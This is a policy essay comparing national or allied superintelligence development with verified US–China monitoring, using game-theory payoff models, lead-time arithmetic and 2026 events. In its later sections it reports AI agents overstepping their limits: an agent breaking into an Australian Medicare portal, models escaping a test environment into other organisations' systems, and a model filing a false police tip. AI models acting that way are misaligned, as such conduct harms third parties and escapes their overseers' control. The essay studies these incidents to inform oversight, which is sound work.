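# National AI development or global monitoring before superintelligence: the two strategies compared

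## The two strategies and the race that separates them

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but companies in the United States and China are working toward it, and governments have two broad ways to respond. Under national development, a state directs or regulates the work inside its own borders, or shares a laboratory with its allies. Rivals make no binding agreement, and officials handle dangers as they appear. Under advance monitoring, rival states arrange to see each other's AI development, and agree on where it is heading, before superintelligence exists. Supporters of national development often argue less from safety than from politics, because they doubt that the United States and China would ever sign anything stronger.

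### The basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, so that each generation would help build a stronger one. AI systems work much faster than people, so human overseers might become unable to follow the process or step in. This danger is central to the case that AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes for inspecting AI companies.

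Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they perform. The economist Li Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a laboratory divides the same chips among serving customers, building stronger models and studying safety. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Verification means the ways one party can check, without relying on trust, that another is keeping an agreement.

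In an agreement between rivals, a capability ceiling is an upper limit on how capable AI systems may be at a given time. An agreed destination is a broader, shared decision about how capable AI may become, by when, under what conditions and for whose benefit. A breakout is one party's attempt to leave or cheat on the agreement and reach superintelligence before the others can respond.

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, but neither government had agreed to anything about superintelligence in the sense used here. Berkowitz (2026) explained in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the phrase is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The Chinese statement on the same deal, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses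 the term "AI" instead.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of software task that models can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could handle twelve-hour tasks. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its products and systems. In one test, a team of Claude agents designed its own experiments on an open alignment problem and closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Choosing which problems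 to work on was still the clearest human advantage. Anthropic and its competitors have released stronger models since. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

Timing matters to both strategies. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year, and Anthropic notes that past verification regimes, such as the one for the US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build. AI Frontiers argues that if new threats arrive faster than officials can assess them, governments will be left with only emergency measures. This is an argument against waiting, but speed also makes treaties harder to negotiate. Anton Leicht argues in his March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, that governments will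 change their minds about what AI is and why it matters several times during a single negotiation, and that each change will reopen whatever the diplomats had settled.

### Who builds, when the rules come, and who can see

Arguments about the two strategies tend to treat three questions as one: who builds the AI, when governments set the rules, and whether rivals can see each other's work. The answers can vary independently.

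The builder might be a regulated private company, a state project or a multinational laboratory, meaning one that several allied governments run together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. (Forethought uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) Even a laboratory shared by many allies is still national development if China stays outside it and has agreed to nothing.

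Leicht calls international governance "a priori" when its rules come before harm and "a posteriori" when they come after. A country pursuing national development can still set strict rules for its own companies in advance, but those rules don't bind its rival.

Two countries could inspect each other's data centres without doing joint research, or share research without knowing what the other was doing in secret. People who propose a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN for AI" often leave open how much countries would see of each other's work. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticises the debate for jumping between such institutional designs with little discussion of how anyone would get into or out of them.

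The United States and China are now close to pure national development, and neither of their recent agreements lets either country inspect the other's laboratories. The September deal created a forum for talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to disclose. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

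### Who holds which view

Leicht states the reactive position most clearly, arguing that meaningful international rules are nearly impossible to agree in advance, so experts should prepare narrow measures for leaders to adopt in a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also expects that a crisis may have to come before rapid progress on global coordination is politically feasible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for an "entente" of democracies that would build advanced AI quickly and draw in other countries until its adversaries were better off accepting its terms. *The Hopium Wars* quotes the plan at length and calls it a suicide race. Forethought tentatively prefers an allied project to the alternatives it considers feasible, though the proposal's author has grown more hesitant since first writing it. Trump has said that beating China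 is the main thing that matters in AI.

On the other side, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, recommends Plan A, a verified US–China agreement that would delay superintelligence to about 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further with a draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence until someone can build it safely. AI Frontiers calls for the US and China to place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing of Plan A, objects to the idea that governments can "react to things as they come up", arguing that they must already know what outcome they want in order to react well.

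Some of the companies now partly support both strategies. Anthropic and OpenAI continue to develop AI, but Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

### Why rivals race

A government can restrain its own laboratories but not foreign ones. In a July 2026 statement, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of leading AI companies say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic similarly argues that whoever secretly continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

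A short pause is less risky for the leader than it sounds, although a long one would still lose it the lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. The follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. As the gap closes, less remains to absorb, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of China or the United States, but the mechanism is plausible.

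Gan then models the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can pause or advance. The numbers below are one country's payoffs in arbitrary units. They account for its chance of surviving, its share of control over the future and its costs.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. So each country advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither country is aggressive or mistaken. The loss from racing comes partly from wasted money and partly from danger. The example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause,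 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control.

### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring changes the game because a country that cheats may get caught. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows by how much. Suppose mutual restraint pays a country *R*, cheating that goes undetected pays *T*, and cheating that the rival detects pays *S*, because the rival responds and the advantage disappears. Let *p* be the chance of detection. A country that cheats can then expect

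(1 − *p*) × *T* + *p* × *S*.

Restraint is at least as good as this when

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *S*).

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *S* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%. A cheater gains 2 if undetected and loses 2 if caught, so a 50% chance of detection is just enough to deter it. If the payoff for undetected cheating, *T*, rises to 9 and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 75%. If *T* were 99, it would be 98%. The main difficulty in applying arms control to superintelligence is that the more decisive a government believes superintelligence would be, the closer to perfect the monitoring must be.

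The payoffs in Gan's table give a lower threshold. A country caught cheating falls back into the open race and gets 1.0, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The gain from cheating undetected is 0.7, while the loss from being caught is 1.5. At the threshold, a government that weighs these payoffs stops wanting to cheat, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond, and the other side has to prefer responding to doing nothing. Even then, both countries racing remains a stable outcome of the game because neither gains by stopping alone, so monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

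### What the model leaves out

The simple version leaves out accidents that harm everyone. Suppose that cheating, detected or not, adds a risk of disaster that lowers the cheat's payoff by one unit on average. With the first set of numbers, *T* falls from 5 to 4 and *S* from 1 to 0, and the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. If the expected loss is two units, the threshold is zero, so a cheat gains nothing even without monitoring and the dilemma disappears.

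*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to argue against racing. If each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too, each needs only enough assurance that its rival is probably cooperating. The worse the race looks compared with cooperation, the less assurance a state needs, so verification could work even if it is far from perfect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models two states deciding whether to keep an AI agreement, likewise finds that the agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe.

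The weak point is that the people deciding have to believe in the danger. A leader who thinks that his own laboratories are careful, or that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated, will subtract little or nothing from *T* and still face the prisoner's dilemma. Leicht observed in 2025 that governments disagreed widely about how important AI would be. So each side has to guess at the other's payoffs. If American officials know only that China's *T* is between 5 and 9, they cannot tell whether a 60% chance of detection would deter Beijing. A cautious government would demand monitoring good enough for the worst case, and its rival might refuse to open its laboratories that far.

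Gan's model also leaves out the risk that inspectors take home military and commercial secrets. It counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In the model, a country that is losing the race can only race or wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a more dangerous possibility, in which a state fears what its rival would do with a decisive advantage and attacks before the rival can get one.

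## How national and allied AI development would be run

Under national development, a government's role can range from testing private companies' models to owning the models itself. Most proposals fit one of four arrangements: private companies under national law, a programme run jointly by the state and companies, a single government project, or a laboratory shared by allied democracies. The arrangements differ in who owns the models, who can stop a training run, how well secrets can be kept and how rivals are treated.

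### Private companies under national law

Private companies own the leading American models and decide what to train and when to release it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would keep that arrangement and add a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. Developers would have to submit any model above a set amount of compute to a qualified outside tester. The tester would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

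This power might come too late to affect an intelligence explosion, because Amodei's proposed penalty applies to deployment, and a company can use a model internally for AI research long before selling it. He accepts that tougher rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons. But he argues against adopting such rules too early, because premature laws can miss the most important risks.

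Current American rules are lighter than this. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers. In the autumn of 2026 Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect leave the industry to regulate itself, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

The federal government can force a private model off the market. On 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The government could restrict the models once they were finished, but Anthropic hadn't needed its approval to train them.

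*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that secrecy is the weakest part of the private arrangement. Based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers, it concludes that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so Beijing may at times know more than Washington about what OpenAI has achieved. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews, although some cases are public, including one in which a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Most of the laboratories had improved their security somewhat by April 2025, but Harris and Harris judged the improvements insufficient.

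### A public-private programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. The Commission's definition of AGI includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so its target was really superintelligence.

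Companies would build the AI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which puts its orders ahead of other customers'. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. The Commission's recommendation leaves open who would own the resulting models and who could halt a training run, and it sets no safety condition. Its stated goal is American leadership, which a programme could achieve without using any of its lead time for safety work.

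Harris and Harris supply much of the detail the Commission left out. They would put the Department of Energy in charge, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI research day to day. So companies would keep doing the research, while the department supervised at a high level and closely watched security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

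Private investors and the government would both fund the project. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Congress would be unlikely to replace all of that spending, so investors would keep funding capability development in return for a share of the profits from models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which earn investors little.

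The project would also need new buildings, because teams studying whether they could upgrade existing data centres to resist a determined state had provisionally concluded that they could not. Some components have no supplier outside China. One attack described in the proposal would cost about $20,000 and could shut down a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, although a fix costs only a few hundred thousand dollars. Under the proposal, the project would also actively disrupt Chinese AI work, which would invite sabotage in return.

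### A single government project

The US government could go further and nationalise the laboratories, or build its own. The state would then own the models, and officials would approve training and release. It could classify the research and limit access to people with security clearances. Washington would also decide what to sell or give to rivals.

A state laboratory could leave a finished model unused for a year without having to answer to shareholders, whereas investors in the partnership will press for a release because they expect a return. But the government would have to find the money itself and hire researchers who may not want to work for it. The doubts that Harris and Harris heard about officials running the research would apply in full. A single government project would also put the most powerful AI under one executive, with fewer outsiders able to object.

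### A laboratory shared by allies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed design for a shared laboratory, with a draft treaty attached. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the last four matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to try to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

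The project would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. The argument is that more control over when to stop and start would be worth bringing AGI sooner.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, would share 10% of the equity, and later buyers could take the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what principles it follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the voting threshold.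 All other shareholders combined would hold 48%, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States.

However, the United States might reach two-thirds of the vote alone, because companies could buy equity but could not vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52/77, or about 68%. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founders consent, which the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits.

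Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the project's compute would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and split the key among the nine founders, six of whom would have to combine their parts to unlock the weights. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. Forethought concedes that Washington might reject the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

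Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they trained no models above 10^27 operations without permission and did not attack members. Countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The draft requires a country to have "verifiably" stayed below the training limit, so even this project would need some way to check what China was doing.

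Forethought weighs the allied project against three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the allied project | Advantages of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | It limits what any one country can do, has more legitimacy, makes formal sharing of benefits more likely and might gain a larger lead from pooled resources | Less bureaucracy, so less risk of falling behind or mismanaging the AI, and fewer parties who could leak secrets |
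| Private companies under regulation | One developer is more likely to have a monopoly, which reduces racing and leaves more time for safety; government involvement could improve security | Less concentrated power and more innovation |
| A UN-led global project | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states and avoids deadlock in the Security Council | More legitimacy, and a better chance of including China and so avoiding a race or a conflict |

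The comparison doesn't include a verified agreement between rivals who keep their own labs, so it cannot show that an allied project is better than advance monitoring. Forethought's author has become more hesitant because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

### What governments have set up so far

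No government has announced anything on the scale of these designs. On 4 October 2026 Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead and to consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. It has no announced role in building AI or approving training runs.

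The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the US Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science from its laboratories' computers and data. Harris and Harris had proposed the same department for a superintelligence project, but the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific discovery.

Allied governments have only discussed working together. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it, according to people who described the talks to reporters. Amodei wanted members to share access to the strongest models and to trade chips and critical components among themselves but not with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for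 an international forum to set standards for testing. The Next Web reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments, and that the US government had forced Anthropic's models offline five days earlier.

This coalition would be much looser than Forethought's laboratory. In Amodei's essay, members would coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and deny chips to adversaries, but each government would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would pool the supply chain, while its companies would still own their models and race one another.

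Beijing's control over Chinese laboratories is harder to judge. Harris and Harris cite reports from early 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports. Local officials reportedly phoned recruiters who tried to hire its staff, and would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. China also announced about one trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure. These measures show that the state protects a valuable company and can intervene when it wants to, but not that officials choose what the company trains. As late as November 2026, two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI, were still setting their own release schedules, and Moonshot was relying on computing power overseas. The Chinese industry looks more like a group of private companies under close political supervision than a single national project.

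### The case for keeping development national

A country can start developing AI alone or with allies without a rival's agreement. Forethought expects a small group to agree faster than a large one. National development also doesn't require foreign inspectors. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, because trust was too low. They still recommend that the project develop ways to verify a future agreement.

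A national project can keep its methods secret but not its existence. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the energy use would reveal it. China would know about the project from the start and would probably speed up its own.

Responsibility can also be clearer if one department or board approves every major training run, because the public then knows whom to blame when a run goes wrong, and officials know whom to call. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked. Responsibility is less clear when companies develop AI under light regulation, since a developer, its outside tester and the regulator can each blame the others.

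Supporters most value a lead that the front-runner can use to work on safety. Forethought sees value in being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion. Harris and Harris argue that a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, which makes a convenient example. Call the lead *L* months, measured by how long the leader took to cover the ground between the two countries. Let *r* be the follower's speed over the same ground, so that *r* = 1 means it moves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader moves a share *s* of its effort from capability to safety and its progress slows in proportion. The follower then catches up after

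*L* / (*r* − 1 + *s*) months,

as long as the figure in brackets is above zero. If it is zero or less, the follower never catches up. With a nine-month lead:

| Follower's speed (*r*) | The leader stops all capability work | The leader moves half its effort to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Caught after 18 months | Never caught |
| 1 | Caught after 9 months | Caught after 18 months |
| 1.5 | Caught after 6 months | Caught after 9 months |

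If the leader and follower move at the same speed, a nine-month lead allows nine months' worth of full-time safety work, however the leader spreads it out. The leader can stop development and work on safety at full effort for nine months, or move half its effort to safety for 18 months. A leader that wants to finish three months ahead can use only six months of its lead. Against a faster follower, spreading the work out reduces the total. At *r* = 1.5, a complete stop allows six months' worth of safety work, while moving half the effort allows only four and a half.

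The follower's speed therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. Gan's follower took twice as long as its lag to catch a stopped leader, so it averaged 0.5 times the leader's earlier speed. But a follower can move faster than the leader did, because it can learn from published results and use AI tools that did not exist when the leader did the same work.

Theft shortens a lead. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and pauses to work on safety. If a rival copies its best model three months into the pause, the leader gets three months of safety work instead of nine. If the rival steals only research methods, worth five months of progress, the lead shrinks to four months. The risk of theft also builds up over a long pause. If the rival has a 10% chance of stealing the model at the end of each month, the leader gets about 6.1 months of safety work on average and has a 43% chance of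 getting all nine. At 25% a month, the average falls to 3.7 months and the chance of getting all nine falls to 10%. This is why Harris and Harris insist that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories.

Competition at home can also use up the lead. If the best American company is nine months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it can't use the country's full nine-month lead to pause without losing first place. A government could fix this by ordering all its companies to slow down together or by merging them into one project, which is part of Forethought's case for a monopoly. The private arrangement therefore fits the lead-time argument poorly unless the state can also pause every domestic developer.

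Even a government with that power might not use it. Harris and Harris recognise that pushing ahead without the tools to control a superintelligence could do more harm than good, but they also stress the need for speed. A leader unsure whether its lead is nine months or three will be tempted to keep all of it. None of the national or allied designs specifies in advance how many months must be used for safety work.

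### Chip controls as a way to keep the lead

Export controls on chips are the main tool for slowing the follower. The United States has tightened them in stages since October 2022, with some reversals. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead and wants allies to adopt matching rules.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant"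 compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small fraction of the number in the clusters that train leading models. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

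The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. A national strategy that relies on a lead needs protection for model weights as well as chips, because anyone who steals the weights can skip the training.

Chinese developers expect the chip rule to delay their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new limits could push it into 2027. If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the gap would halve the company's rate of progress.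 In the example above, a nine-month lead would then allow an 18-month pause. But that figure depends on a complete cutoff and extends one company's forecast to all of China.

Another reason for the delay at Z.AI is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Distillation lets a follower gain some of the leader's progress through ordinary use of the leader's products, without stealing the weights. A leader that sells its best model to the public therefore gives up part of its lead unless it can prevent distillation.

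Chinese companies are also adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Harris and Harris also point to China's progress in making its own chips and its lead in building power stations. Controls can slow a follower for a time, but each gain in efficiency or domestic chip production lets it speed up again. The leader may not notice until the gap has narrowed.

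## Responding after something goes wrong

A lead over a rival gives a country time to prevent accidents, but national development also relies on governments and companies to respond well when one happens. Someone has to notice the accident and report it to people with the power to act, who then have to decide what to do and carry it out. A developer can patch the fault or withdraw the model. A legislature can pass a law, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks it. A government can impose sanctions on a foreign laboratory or, in the extreme case, use force against it. Each step depends on the one before, so if nobody notices an accident for two months, the whole response is delayed by at least that long.

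### The case for reacting

Rules written early may address the wrong danger. Amodei's proposed regulator, for example, could block the release of a dangerous model. But the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was running inside the company, without the usual safeguards of a public product. A law that dealt only with releases would not have covered it. Officials who write rules after such a case know more about which dangers to address.

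Disclosing one incident can also lead to the discovery of others. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and urged other laboratories to do similar searches.

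Incidents also push politicians to act. After the Australian breach, the government commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another calls for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It settled on these plans less than eight weeks after the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

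Many older technologies came under regulation after something went wrong. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, was therefore itself a reaction to an accident. But aircraft changed little between the collision and the new law, and the collision did not damage the rest of aviation. Reacting to AI accidents would work as well only if AI also changed slowly enough and its accidents stayed small enough.

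### How long the responses took in 2026

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

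OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, or that it kept its access. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was nonetheless angry about the delay.

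The second case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

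| | Incident | Developer noticed it | Developer told the agency | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 more days) | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 more days) | 81 days |

Most of the Philadelphia delay, and probably most of the Australian Medicare delay, came before the developer had noticed anything, which limits how much a reporting deadline can help. If a law had required both companies to report within three days of discovery, the Medicare delay would have fallen from 83 days to at most 57, but the Philadelphia delay only from 81 to 75. Reporting laws therefore also need to require developers to look for incidents.

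Finding past incidents is hard even for a company that has all the records. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work but missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

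Services Australia and the Philadelphia police both learned of the incidents from the developers, and might never have found out otherwise. A foreign laboratory may disclose less, and it is unclear which incidents either country would have to report through the new US–China alert channel.

These cases may exaggerate how slow a response to a serious accident would be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that a group of incidents like the Philadelphia one had minimal real-world impact. Companies would probably respond faster to a disaster. A disaster would also often be easier to notice, though not if an AI hid what it had done. People can act quickly once they know about a problem. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw that models had reached the internet, and in June the US government got two Anthropic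 models taken offline worldwide by imposing export controls.

### What a delay costs when research speeds up

A two-month delay does limited harm if AI changes little in that time, but during an intelligence explosion AI could change a great deal in two months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

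**A worked example.** Suppose AI research runs ten times faster than now, and a developer takes two months to notice and report an incident. The progress made during the delay is

2 months × 10 = 20 months of progress at today's pace.

Anthropic's four-month doubling time for the length of software tasks gives a rough idea of the difference. If a model can handle a 12-hour task, two months at today's pace is half a doubling, and the next model can handle about 17 hours. At ten times the pace, two months is five doublings, and the next model can handle 12 × 32 = 384 hours, or more than two months of full-time human work. This assumes that the trend continues and that models improve ten times faster when research does, neither of which is certain.

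For delays to do no more harm than they do now, everyone would have to respond ten times faster too, in about six days instead of two months. In Australia, news of the breach took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the country's new AI laws are due to start in 2027. Even if they start on 1 January, more than six months will have passed since the breach. At the faster rate, AI would make more than five years' worth of today's progress in that time, so the laws would apply to systems very different from the one that prompted them.

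AI can speed up parts of the response. In Anthropic's second search, an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them, which would have taken human readers years. Detecting problems might therefore keep up with faster research, at least in laboratories that search for them and can trust the AI they use. Ministers, legislators and courts have no similar way to speed up, unless they let AI make their decisions too.

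### Which harms can still be undone

People could mostly repair the harm from the Australian and Philadelphia incidents. Police could discard the false tip, and Services Australia could close the hole in its portal. Companies can withdraw a faulty product, replace stolen passwords or compensate customers for lost money. In such cases, a two-month delay usually means two more months of damage, after which the damage stops.

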